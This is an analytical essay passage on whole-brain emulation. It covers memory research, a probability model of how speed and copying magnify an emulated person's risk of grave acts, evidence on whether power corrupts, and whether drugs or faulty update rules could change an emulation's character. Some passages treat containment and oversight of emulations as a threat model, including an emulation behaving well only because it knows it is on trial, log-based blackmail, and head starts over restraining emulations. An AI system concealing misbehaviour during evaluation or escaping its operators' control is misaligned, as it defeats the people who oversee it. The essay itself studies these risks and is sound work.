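
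An emulation might not have perfect memory. Many memories share the same connections, so storing a new one can weaken part of an old one, and model networks that resist change too strongly have trouble learning anything new. Engineers might add simulated neurons to make room, but they would need more chips and would have to know how to wire the new neurons in. Adding neurons might also change what the emulation wanted.

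A less drastic edit would leave the update rules alone. Software could log which neurons fired during an event and make them fire again on request. In experiments that Richards and Frankland review, researchers tagged the neurons that were active while an animal learned something, and switching those neurons on later was enough to produce what the researchers call artificial recall. We can only guess whether an emulation would remember the event clearly, since many of the surrounding connections would have changed in the meantime.

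None of these edits would make memory infallible, because they would preserve mistakes along with everything else. If the emulation misheard a remark, it would go on remembering the wrong words.

### Why forgetting may be useful

Richards and Frankland argue that the purpose of memory is to help an animal make good decisions, and that forgetting serves this purpose partly by reducing the influence of outdated information. Suppose a colleague arrives late for 90 of the first 100 meetings, then moves closer to the office and is punctual for the next 50. Someone who gives all 150 meetings equal weight will put the chance of lateness at 60 per cent, while someone who remembers only the last 20 will correctly expect the colleague to be on time.

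Forgetting also removes accidental detail. After a dog bite, it is more useful to remember that growling dogs may bite than the exact dog, street and weather, because no later encounter will match every detail. The corresponding mistake in statistics is overfitting, where a rule fits past cases so closely that it fails on new ones.

However, stored memories don't all have to count equally. A statistician can keep all 150 records of the colleague's arrivals and still give the recent ones more weight. An emulation with an ordinary forgetful brain and a complete log could do the same. The argument for forgetting is stronger for an edited brain, because an old connection that never weakened would keep influencing decisions even if the emulation thought it shouldn't.

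Richards and Frankland's human example is Solomon Shereshevsky, the "Patient S." of the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria. According to Luria, he could forget something only by willing himself to. He remembered single instances in great detail but could not generalise from them. This fits the theory, but he was one man, known mostly through one observer. Luria also described extremely vivid mental imagery and a mixing of the senses, either of which might have made abstract thought difficult even if he forgot normally.

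### People who remember almost every day

A different kind of exceptional memory has since turned up in more people. In *A Case of Unusual Autobiographical Remembering*, Parker, Cahill and McGaugh (2006) described a woman, AJ, who spent an excessive amount of time recalling her personal past, with considerable accuracy. They called her memory "nonstop, uncontrollable, and automatic". Psychologists now call this highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM).

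In *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (2012), LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues tested 115 people who believed they had HSAM. The first quiz asked about public events and their dates. The second gave people ten random dates from their own lives and asked for the day of the week, a public event from about that time and something they had done that day. Thirty-one people passed both, and 11 of them came to the laboratory. There they described events such as their first day at university, and the researchers checked what they could against photographs, diaries, transcripts and weather records. Ten of the 11 made no errors in the details the researchers could check, and the other made one.

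In *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) then tried to give such people false memories. They compared 20 people with HSAM, some of them from the earlier studies, with 38 others of similar age and sex. Participants studied lists of related words and later said whether certain linked words had been on them. They also looked at photographs of two crimes and then read accounts containing six false details. Finally, the researchers suggested to them that footage existed of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001, although there is none.

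| Test | Study | People with HSAM | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public events and dates, share of points | LePort and colleagues | 56.5% | 12.9% |
| Ten random dates, share of points | LePort and colleagues | 85% | 8.2% |
| Repeating strings of digits, score | LePort and colleagues | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Learning pairs of words, score | LePort and colleagues | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Linked words wrongly recognised | Patihis and colleagues | 70.3% | 70.8% |
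| False details accepted, out of six | Patihis and colleagues | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Claimed on a questionnaire to have seen the footage | Patihis and colleagues | 20% | 29% |

The differences on the digits, the word pairs, the linked words and the footage were small enough to be due to chance. The samples are also small (the last row compares 4 people out of 20 with 11 out of 38), so HSAM might still give some modest protection against false memories, but it clearly does not give immunity. The HSAM group accepted more false details from the written accounts than the comparison group, apparently because they became more absorbed in what they read. Outside records therefore have a weakness, since reading a log that somebody had altered could change what an emulation remembered.

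The ability is also mostly limited to a person's own life, according to *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 studies. In one study, people with the ability chatted with an experimenter and later remembered their own side of the conversation unusually well, but they remembered the experimenter's stories no better than other people did. Shereshevsky was nearly the reverse. He memorised long lists, but LePort and colleagues note that he described living his personal life "as in a haze".

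People with HSAM do forget, but they may forget personal events more slowly than other people. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) found that people with HSAM recalled no more events than others after a week, but did better after a month, a year and ten years. If so, a snapshot that operators saved within a week of an event would capture about as much of it as an exceptional memory would.

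People with HSAM can also forget on instruction, at least when the material is impersonal. In *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*, Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues (2025) showed single words to 12 people with HSAM and 30 others, and told them after each word to remember or forget it. Both groups later recognised fewer of the words they had been told to forget than of those they had been told to remember, by 10 percentage points in the HSAM group and 12 in the other. Brain scans showed that several regions were more active in the HSAM group during the task, which the researchers interpret as extra effort. So none of these people has a brain that never forgets, which is what an edit to an emulation would try to produce.

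### Bad memories and grudges

Medical Xpress (2013) reports that AJ, who later gave her name as Jill Price, said bad memories were always around to trouble her, but that other people with HSAM tend to lead ordinary lives. In LePort and colleagues' first group, depression scores averaged 7.6, against 2.7 in the comparison group. The difference could have been due to chance, and both averages fell within the minimal range.

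Obsessional habits are more common. Nine of those 11 people hoarded things, needed their possessions in a precise order or avoided germs. In a later group of 30, Talbot and colleagues report, obsessional symptoms were about as strong as in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. These findings don't show that remembering so much makes people obsessional. Participants said they enjoyed going over dates in their minds, and this rehearsal might keep the memories strong.

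Some people with HSAM may be good at keeping unwanted memories out of mind. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) proposed this hypothesis in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* and set out to test it on one person with HSAM. If they are right, engineers who stopped an emulation from forgetting without also strengthening its control over unwanted memories could leave it worse off than AJ.

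Grudges depend on feelings as well as facts. Three weeks or six months after an election, people with HSAM were no better than others at remembering how they had felt about it, according to Talbot and colleagues' review. Patihis and colleagues found them more consistent than others about some emotions but not all. So a person might remember every word of an insult but no longer clearly remember how angry it made them.

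None of the 20 studies in the review lists resentment or forgiveness among its aims, so the idea that near-complete recall would make an emulation vengeful is a guess. An emulation inclined to dwell on insults could reread a log of the exact words every subjective day, which might keep it angry. It might also find from the log that the remark was milder than it remembered. People forgive many things they remember perfectly well, and an emulation of someone who does so could presumably still do it.

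These few people are also a poor guide to an edited brain because researchers have identified only about a hundred of them, many of whom came forward themselves, and the same volunteers appear in several studies. They typically noticed their ability at about the age of ten and had decades to get used to it. An edit would change an adult mind overnight and might affect every kind of memory. Animal experiments could test the edit more directly. Researchers could block forgetting in mice for several months, then move their food and measure how long the mice kept returning to the old place.

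## How speed, memory and copying magnify a person's dispositions

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as losing one's temper when contradicted or admitting mistakes. An emulation of a short-tempered person would lose its temper over the same things as that person, but it might encounter them far more often, in many places at once, and with fewer people able to object. Feygin and colleagues argue that the first person to be emulated should be chosen carefully because of this kind of magnification.

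### The premises

Their argument has several steps, and they support some much better than others.

| Step | Claim | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The emulation starts with the original's memories, personality and values | An explicit assumption |
| Development | It then changes with its own experience | An explicit assumption |
| Speed and memory | It does hours of human thinking in a fraction of a second and forgets nothing | Assertion |
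| Superintelligence | It inevitably becomes more intelligent than any person | A brief argument that nothing would stop it, and that it would probably have the internet |
| No natural death | It will probably become malicious at some point | Assertion, with a reference to earlier work by Yampolskiy |
| Conclusion | The character of the first original will shape everyone's future | Inference from the steps above |

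The argument for superintelligence amounts to the question of what would stop a mind as good as ours from surpassing its creators. Several things might. Extra time doesn't supply ideas that a person lacks, the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, and whoever pays for them can switch them off. Feygin and colleagues themselves expect people to be able to contain emulations by the time uploading is possible. If they are right, much of the danger they describe goes away.

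The paper's only argument that an emulation would eventually turn malicious is that it is "deathless". The claim might rest on simple arithmetic. If the chance of turning malicious were 0.1 per cent in every subjective year, the total chance would reach 95 per cent over 3,000 years and approach certainty after that. But the yearly chance might fall as the emulation settled into its habits. If it started at 0.1 per cent and each year fell to 99 per cent of its previous value, the total would stay just under 10 per cent however long the emulation ran. A long life makes malice likely only if the yearly chance stays high enough, and the paper gives no reason to think it would. The claim also undercuts the paper's advice to choose a kind original, because if nearly every deathless mind turns malicious, that choice only delays the malice.

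80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same premise. It warns that because emulations would not die or age, they could lock in values for a long time, which in the worst cases could mean a stable totalitarian state. Even if emulation made a dictator no crueller, his subjects could no longer expect to outlive him.

The magnification argument assumes only that an emulation keeps enough of the original person's character to act in recognisably the same way, and that it gains more scope to do so. It could gain that scope by making more decisions in a calendar year, by making decisions with larger effects, or because other people become less able to restrain it. The emulation doesn't have to become superintelligent or malicious for the argument to work.

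### More decisions in a calendar year

Let *p* be the chance that an emulation commits a grave act, such as sabotaging a city's water supply, in one subjective year. If *p* never changes and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *N* years without a grave act is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. With *n* copies running at a speed-up factor of *s* for *t* calendar years, *N* is *s* × *n* × *t*, so the chance of at least one grave act is

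*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*snt*)

Nobody has measured *p*, so the value of 0.1 per cent used here is only an illustration. A person with that *p* would have about a 4 per cent chance of committing a grave act in a 40-year career. One emulation running at five times natural speed would have a 0.5 per cent chance in a calendar year. If *snt* reaches 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent.

Two hundred copies running at five times natural speed would live through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, as would a single copy at 1,000 times. On 2026 hardware, the two hundred copies would need 20,000 H100-equivalents each, or 4 million in all. That is a tenth of the projected world total, and renting them would cost about $70 billion. Cheaper computing would make running this many copies realistic, especially if a hardware overhang had built up before anyone got emulation to work.

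The formula probably exaggerates the effect of speed, because many temptations come from outside events, which don't speed up with the emulation. A treasurer can steal from the annual budget only once a year, however fast he thinks. If nine tenths of the occasions for a grave act depend on outside events and only one tenth on the emulation's own thinking, a copy running at 1,000 times natural speed for a year meets about 101 years' worth of occasions, and the risk falls from 63 per cent to just under 10 per cent. This reduction doesn't apply to extra copies if each has its own job and its own budget to steal from.

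### When some people are more dangerous than others

The formula treats everyone as equally likely to do something terrible. At the opposite extreme, 1 per cent of people would have a *p* of 10 per cent and everyone else a *p* of zero, which gives the same average of 0.1 per cent. But if the operators pick an original at random, the risk can never pass 1 per cent, because 99 times out of 100 they will pick someone who would never do it.

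The truth is presumably somewhere in between. In the last column of the table, ordinary people have a *p* of 0.05 per cent and a dangerous 1 per cent have a *p* of 5.05 per cent, so the average is again 0.1 per cent.

| Subjective years in total | Everyone alike | 1% dangerous, the rest harmless | 1% dangerous, the rest slightly risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.41% | 0.48% |
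| 50 | 4.9% | 0.99% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 40% |

Screening candidates is useless if everyone is equally dangerous, and the only way to reduce the risk is then to run fewer copies, more slowly or for less time. But if only a few people are dangerous, screening matters far more than other measures. Limits on running time would then do little after the early years, because an emulation of a dangerous person has about a 90 per cent chance of acting within 22 subjective years.

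The models also differ in how much a good record should lower the expected risk. Suppose an emulation spends 50 subjective years in a confined trial and does nothing wrong. If everyone is alike, this record doesn't change the expected risk for the following year. If 1 per cent of people are dangerous and the rest harmless, the chance that the operators have picked a dangerous one falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 19,000. That assumes the trial offers real opportunities to do harm and the emulation doesn't behave well merely because it knows it is on trial.

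Feygin and colleagues hope to upload several people from different backgrounds at once. If everyone is alike, the risk from a thousand subjective years is the same whether they come from one original or many. If one person in 100 is dangerous, each additional original chosen at random raises the chance of including a dangerous person, and with 100 originals that chance is 63 per cent. But the dangerous person would then be among many others who might stop them, whereas copying a single dangerous person would produce a population of dangerous emulations.

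Both extremes give the same average of one grave act per 1,000 subjective years. The risk is spread evenly over all the possible originals if everyone is alike. When the danger is concentrated, there is a 99 per cent chance of no grave acts in that time and a 1 per cent chance of about a hundred, if nobody intervenes. Someone who cares about the total harm should therefore find the two equally bad. But if a single act could destroy civilisation, no others could follow it, and the concentrated case would be much safer.

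In the mixed case, the benefit of screening depends on how much subjective time the emulations run for. Over five subjective years, screening out the dangerous 1 per cent would roughly halve the risk, from 0.48 to 0.25 per cent. Over 1,000 years it would cut the risk only from 40 to 39 per cent, because the small faults of ordinary people would have had time to add up. Careful selection is therefore most useful for a first emulation that runs briefly, and it cannot replace limits on speed and copying once many emulations are running.

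### Larger effects from a single decision

The harm an emulation's decisions can do depends mostly on its job. One that answers complaints for a furniture shop can do little damage at any speed, while one that approves safety tests for power stations can do a great deal even at natural speed.

Copying can magnify the effects of a person's habits, even in an ordinary job. If the owners of a company like the way one emulation runs a factory, they can put copies of it in charge of 500 factories as soon as they have the chips. If the original has a habit of skipping dull checks that would have caused an accident at one factory, all 500 now have a manager with that habit. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that speed and copying together could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers.

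Copies of one snapshot would also tend to make the same decision when they faced the same situation. If all 500 managers received the same tempting bribe on their first morning, their responses would be more like one decision with 500 times the effect than 500 separate decisions. The chance that at least one manager gave in would be lower than the formula implies, and the chance that they all did would be much higher. At first, none of them would have a colleague who saw the offer differently, though the copies would become less alike as their experiences differed.

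Memory can make an emulation's decisions more effective by letting it build on what it did before. With a searchable log, an emulation could find every favour a colleague owed it and every rule it had seen him break. A manipulative emulation could use the log for blackmail, while a conscientious one could use it to keep promises that a busy human would have forgotten. Snapshots might help even more. With a realistic stand-in for the other side, an emulation that controlled its own snapshots could practise a difficult negotiation a hundred times from the same starting point and keep the version that went best.

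### Weaker restraint

Many people never act on their worst impulses because somebody objects, or because they get tired or change jobs before they get the chance. A fast emulation would give others less time to object, and it would not necessarily get tired or leave its job.

Copying could also weaken the restraint that comes from needing accomplices. A large fraud usually needs several people, any of whom may go to the police. If each of ten accomplices independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is only 35 per cent. If the accomplices are ten copies of one person and all decide alike, it is 90 per cent. Copies of someone who would certainly report the fraud would instead make it harder to carry out.

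Whoever controlled the computers could pause or reset an emulation, so an obedient emulation might magnify that person's dispositions instead of its own. A ruthless owner with a thousand copies of a mild, dutiful clerk could do a lot of harm even if none of the copies wanted to.

Weaker restraint would let an emulation act on wishes it already had. If power also changes people, weaker restraint could raise *p* itself, even if the original person had always behaved well.

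### Whether power corrupts people or reveals them

In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) note that the consequences of power are not always predictably negative, although having it usually brings a sense of entitlement. They define power as the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. By this definition, speed alone gives an emulation no power. It must also be given, or take for itself, choices to make and people who depend on those choices.

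Several experiments suggest that power mostly brings out people's existing dispositions. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh's *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001) distinguished people who care for others' needs without keeping score from people who expect a fair return. The researchers used unobtrusive cues to bring power to participants' minds, using words in one study and features of the surroundings in two others. The people who didn't keep score then behaved in more socially responsible ways, while those who expected a return tended towards self-interest.

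DeCelles and colleagues report a similar division in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they measured moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. They concluded that feeling powerful goes with more self-interest only in people with a weak moral identity, and with less in people with a strong one.

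Guinote, Weick and Cai (2012) argue in *Does power magnify the expression of dispositions?* that power makes people rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. In three experiments, they measured participants' dispositions, gave them more or less power, and examined their judgements of other people, their preferences among charities and their strategies in an economic game. Powerful participants followed their own dispositions more closely than powerless ones did, but this difference disappeared when the researchers first brought an alternative to participants' minds. If that is right, a powerful emulation might act on a recent suggestion as readily as on its character, and whoever chose what it read would have considerable influence over it.

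Much of this evidence depends on priming, the use of slight cues to influence later behaviour, which has an extremely poor replication record. That weakens its support for the hope of making emulations safe by picking good people. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings about social behaviour.

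| Who ran the replication | Number | Significant effect in the original direction | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The review covers social priming in general, not power priming specifically. But Chen's method is a form of social priming, so her results deserve little weight until an independent team repeats them.

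Other experimenters ask participants to recall an occasion when they had power. Lammers and colleagues found that the effects of this exercise on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily the memory came to mind. They suggest, plausibly, that this could explain some failed replications. But remembering a time in charge is quite different from being in charge of someone whose pay depends on the decision.

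Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people actual power over other people's money. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with either one or three followers. A selfish option paid the leader more but cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders also had a fourth, even more selfish option. The table gives the estimated probability that a leader chose selfishly.

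| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent picked the selfish option. Later, 72 of the leaders received two more followers and then the very selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness at the start, 19 per cent of those who gained power never chose selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 47 per cent of the others. The estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 per cent for the leaders who gained power, but stayed between 13 and 15 per cent for the rest.

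The result for honesty counts against the idea that power only reveals character. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty in a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier behaved less selfishly at first. But as their power grew, they became more selfish at about the same rate as the rest. An honest original might therefore start with a lower *p* that still rises with power. However, 168 leaders is a small sample for detecting such an interaction, so honesty could give some protection that the experiment missed.

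The experiment also changed more than the leaders' power. With three followers instead of one, each follower lost 20 points rather than 60 when the leader chose the ordinary selfish option, which may have made it look milder. The very selfish option gave the leader an extra 150 points, compared with 50 for the ordinary one, so leaders with more power also faced a larger temptation. This hardly matters for emulations, since real power usually brings larger temptations too. But it is harder to conclude that power changed the leaders' character, because they might have chosen the very selfish option at the start if it had been available.

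Giurge, Van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used a similar design with real payments and varied both how many followers leaders had and how much power they had to enforce decisions. Power increased leaders' self-interest both inside and outside the setting where they held it. The study also found suggestive evidence that having more followers increased self-interest partly by weakening principled moral reasoning. These findings are better supported than those of the priming studies. An emulation that became more self-interested while managing a warehouse might remain so in its next job.

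Biology may explain some of the differences between people. In Bendahan's second experiment, selfishness rose with power more than twice as steeply among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) reasoned that narcissism might be the link, and tested whether power would raise it most in people with high testosterone. They told some participants they would be the boss in a group task and others that everyone would have equal control. PsyPost reports that prospective bosses with high testosterone agreed more with statements such as "I insist on getting the respect that is due to me". About 85 per cent of the sample had low or average testosterone and showed no such change. If an emulation included hormones, their levels would be numbers in a program that an engineer could lower, though nobody knows what else that would change.

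Power over others also differs from control over one's own life. Cislak and colleagues (2018) studied 557 employees and found that a high position affected exploitativeness and aggressiveness differently through power over others than through personal control. The two often rise together in human careers. An emulation, however, might manage thousands of people and be unable to stop its operator from resetting it, and no experiment on managers or students has tested that combination.

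The experiments with real money suggest that power makes many people somewhat more selfish, and affects some much more than others. This is closer to the mixed case in the first table of risks than to either extreme. But a student keeping a few extra dollars is far less serious than someone sabotaging a water supply, and the experiments don't show how far power raises the chance of a grave act.

### Good dispositions grow too

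Compassion, patience and honesty would spread through copies as easily as vanity. Feygin and colleagues think a compassionate original could only make the emulation more likely to be compassionate. Power may also favour neither good traits nor bad ones. Galinsky and colleagues (2003) argue in *From power to action* that power makes people readier to act, whatever the social consequences. This would explain why earlier studies found both more selfishness and more generosity among the powerful.

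Suppose an emulated medical researcher makes one important discovery every ten subjective years and has a 0.1 per cent chance (*p*) of committing a grave act in each subjective year. On average, her first grave act comes after 1,000 subjective years, by which time she has made about 100 discoveries. The ratio is the same whether she runs at natural speed for a thousand years or as 200 copies at five times that speed for one year. Speed and copying bring forward the good and the harm equally, so they can't turn a beneficial person into a harmful one if everything else stays the same.

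But other people would not react any faster. They would have time over a thousand calendar years to notice that the researcher was becoming reckless and to repair what she had broken, but very little time over one year. Some harms also can't be repaired. A hundred medical discoveries would not make up for a single act that killed most of humanity, so even a very good original might not be worth running at that scale if her *p* was above zero.

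Extra time might also lower *p*. People do some of their worst things in haste, and an emulation with several subjective minutes before each reply could calm down or ask for advice, unless it was inclined to brood.

Fast, well-meaning emulations might also protect people from dangers unrelated to emulation. Scientific American suggests that they might find solutions to threats such as global warming and nuclear weapons before these become unmanageable. It adds that they could also bring new dangers. If they all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could wipe them out.

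Well-meaning emulations might be able to restrain harmful ones, but a head start would matter more at higher speeds. A harmful emulation that started one calendar month before a well-meaning one would be five subjective months ahead if both ran at five times natural speed, and 83 subjective years ahead at 1,000 times.

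## Whether personality and values survive the copying

Running an emulation faster or duplicating it can only magnify the character it has. If the original copying changed the person, a kind person might produce an unkind emulation, and carefully choosing whom to emulate would achieve little. Nobody has copied the character of any animal, so the evidence comes from research on memory, from drugs and injuries that change people, and from argument.

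### The case for an intact transfer

During some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until circulation stops and the brain falls electrically silent. Patients still have their long-term memories when they wake. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite this as evidence that long-term memory does not need continuous brain activity. They add that drugs that block the production of new proteins disrupt a memory if given to an animal around the time of training, but not if given six or more days later. Old memories therefore seem to be stored in something fairly stable.

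The same reasoning applies to character. Surgeons would presumably have noticed if these patients regularly woke with different tempers or loyalties. If lasting traits survive a halt in the brain's electrical activity, they must lie in its physical structure, and an emulation that reproduced enough of that structure would have them too.

This is a good argument, but "structure" covers everything from the layout of nerve fibres to single protein molecules, and a connectome contains only the larger features. Character may depend more than memory does on the smaller ones. Remembering a colleague's name requires particular changes in particular places, and connections between neurons are the obvious candidate, although *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) concludes that most studies support this idea without proving it. How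 easily someone is frightened could depend instead on the number of receptors of a certain kind across millions of cells, which electron microscope images mostly don't show.

Twin and family studies attribute roughly 40 per cent of the differences in people's personality scores to genes, which act through proteins. A laboratory could read the original person's DNA from any small piece of tissue, but nobody can yet work out from a person's genome how their brain cells behave.

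### What the surveys asked

Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors asked two groups of neuroscientists about memory. One group had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

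| | Neuroscientists | Biostasis practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 4,103 | 46 |
| People who replied | 312 | 22 |
| Agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in connections and their strengths | 70.5% | 81% |
| Chance they gave to emulation | 40% (median) that a well-preserved brain could in theory yield one | 62% (mean) that it will ever be able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 |

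The last row compares answers to different questions, so the gap between 40 and 62 per cent means little.

Neuroscientists disagree more than the 70.5 per cent figure suggests. Only 45.6 per cent thought anyone could, even in principle, read one specific memory from a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1 per cent thought not. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for the chance that a preserved brain retains at least some readable memories, the median answer was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, and few were near the median.

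The median probability estimate for emulation rose from 40 to 62 per cent if researchers could also record the living brain before preserving it. *How likely is brain preservation to work?* reports that the main criticism was that static structure alone is not enough. That is a serious difficulty for human emulation because researchers are limited in what they can record from living mammal brains.

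Both samples may lean towards optimism. Only 12.1 per cent of the memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of the conference group replied, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it should not have particularly attracted emulation enthusiasts. According to Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*, the three people who ran that survey all work in cryonics and later ran a similar survey of doctors, whose estimate for successful revival was 25.5 per cent. The biostasis survey is more clearly biased, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely spend ten years in a field they think is hopeless.

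A larger problem is that the surveys barely covered character. The neuroscientists answered questions about memory. The practitioners came closer when asked what would convince them, with over 95 per cent confidence, that a preserved brain still held most long-term memories and the information critical for personal identity. Seventeen of 21 would accept traceable connections as sufficient, and four said no such measurement could convince them. One respondent first wanted experiments showing that when the connections in a mammal's brain are preserved, its memories are too. An equivalent experiment for values would be harder to design.

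### Why slightly wrong update rules might change the person

The argument that copying would alter personality and values starts from the difference between fast signalling and slower learning in the brain. Fast signalling seems robust, since many people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. Learning over hours and days seems more delicate, because it depends on chains of enzymes, genes switching on and off, and the making of new proteins, and drugs, stress or lack of sleep can disturb all of these.

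An emulation whose update rules were slightly wrong would probably resemble its original after years of taking some drug. It would have the same memories and way of speaking, but it would learn different lessons from experience and handle its feelings differently, and in time it might care about different things. Larger errors could push it into states that no living brain can reach, and nobody can predict how it would behave then.

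The rules by which neurons change are hard to get right because a scan can't reveal them. Researchers can follow living neurons in a dish, but only under artificial conditions. One plan is to grow neurons, stimulate them and take them apart at set times to see what has changed. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be needed, but a rough estimate is that one million would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion.

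Tumours and wounds make signalling look more robust, compared with learning, than it is. They remove tissue in one place, while a mistake in an update rule affects every neuron that uses it. A fairer test of signalling would make a small change to every neuron at once. Alcohol does roughly that, and it alters people's behaviour within the hour. The fly model uses a single number for the effect of every synapse, which suggests that mistakes in an emulation's signalling might well be equally widespread. The practical difference is that operators would notice bad signalling on the first day, while bad update rules might take months to show.

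Whether a small error stays small depends on how the brain corrects itself. Suppose a wrong rule makes one group of connections 0.1 per cent too strong each day. If nothing corrects this and the errors compound, the connections will be 44 per cent too strong after a year. But suppose some other process removes a share *c* of the accumulated excess each day, while the error adds *e*. The excess then settles at

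*e*/*c*

which is only 2 per cent if *c* is 5 per cent.

Real neurons that fire too much tend to weaken their inputs, which helps keep their activity stable. But this process is one of the update rules, so the modellers could get it wrong too. It also has no direct bearing on what the person wants, so someone could develop a gambling problem while their brain's average activity stayed steady.

### Antidepressants and temperament

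Millions of people have spent years taking drugs that change their brain chemistry, so part of this argument can be checked. In Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues' *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), 120 adults with moderate to severe depression received paroxetine, 60 received a placebo and 60 received cognitive therapy. Paroxetine is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), which slows the removal of the transmitter serotonin from the gaps between neurons. The participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and their symptoms.

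People on the placebo became much less depressed, by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel low) fell by only 0.18. Compared with placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. So the drug seems to have changed temperament more than recovery alone would explain. NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* notes that the drug might instead act on a third factor that underlies both mood and personality.

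In this trial, both drugs and cognitive therapy, which consists of conversation and exercises, changed personality more than the placebo did. A change in an emulation's personality scores would therefore not prove that the copying was faulty.

The effect looks much weaker in healthy people. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave 80 healthy people with a depressed parent or sibling either another SSRI or a placebo for four weeks.

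| Average change over four weeks | Escitalopram | Placebo | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, longer questionnaire | −3.0 | +1.0 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism, shorter questionnaire | −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.73 |
| Agreeableness | +2.4 | −1.3 | 0.046 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.9 | −2.3 | 0.07 |

None of these differences remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The trial was short and the dose low, so it could have missed a modest effect. Knorr and colleagues also mention an earlier trial in which four weeks of paroxetine made healthy people more sociable and less prone to negative feelings, though only 26 participants took the drug.

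SSRIs probably shift temperament in depressed people and may do so slightly in others. This only weakly supports the idea that a chemical error would change an emulation's values, because someone who worries less may still keep promises and vote the same way.

### Dopamine drugs and gambling

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine, a transmitter that helps start movements. Dopamine also helps determine how strongly a reward or disappointment changes the neural connections that led to it, so it is part of the brain's update rules. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate some of the receptors that dopamine does. Some develop impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behavior.

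Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018) followed patients over several years in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. Within five years, 51.5 per cent of patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist had experienced an impulse control disorder, compared with 12.4 per cent of those who had never taken one (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson’s patients taking dopamine agonists*). Doctors chose who got the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away after patients stopped, which is hard to explain unless the drugs caused them.

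Corvol and colleagues found no strong link with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Two treatments for the same dopamine shortage had quite different effects on behaviour. Modellers who got dopamine roughly right might therefore produce an emulation that moved and spoke normally but could not stop gambling.

A larger study counted only current problems and found lower rates. HealthDay's *Parkinson's Drugs Tied to Compulsive Behaviors* (2010) reports that among 3,090 patients at 46 centres in the United States and Canada, 13.6 per cent had at least one impulse control disorder and 5 per cent had a gambling problem. Among those taking agonists, 17.1 per cent had a disorder, so at any one time most people on these drugs behave much as they always did.

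Some people's personalities are more vulnerable than others' to changes in the brain. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* lists the risk factors for gambling in Parkinson's patients, which include impulsiveness, depression, getting the disease young, and a personal or family history of drug or alcohol abuse. Yet the same review notes that people with Parkinson's are generally described as cautious, punctual and uninterested in novelty. An error in an emulation's update rules might likewise ruin the character of one person's emulation and barely affect another's, so success with one person would not show that the method was safe for the next.

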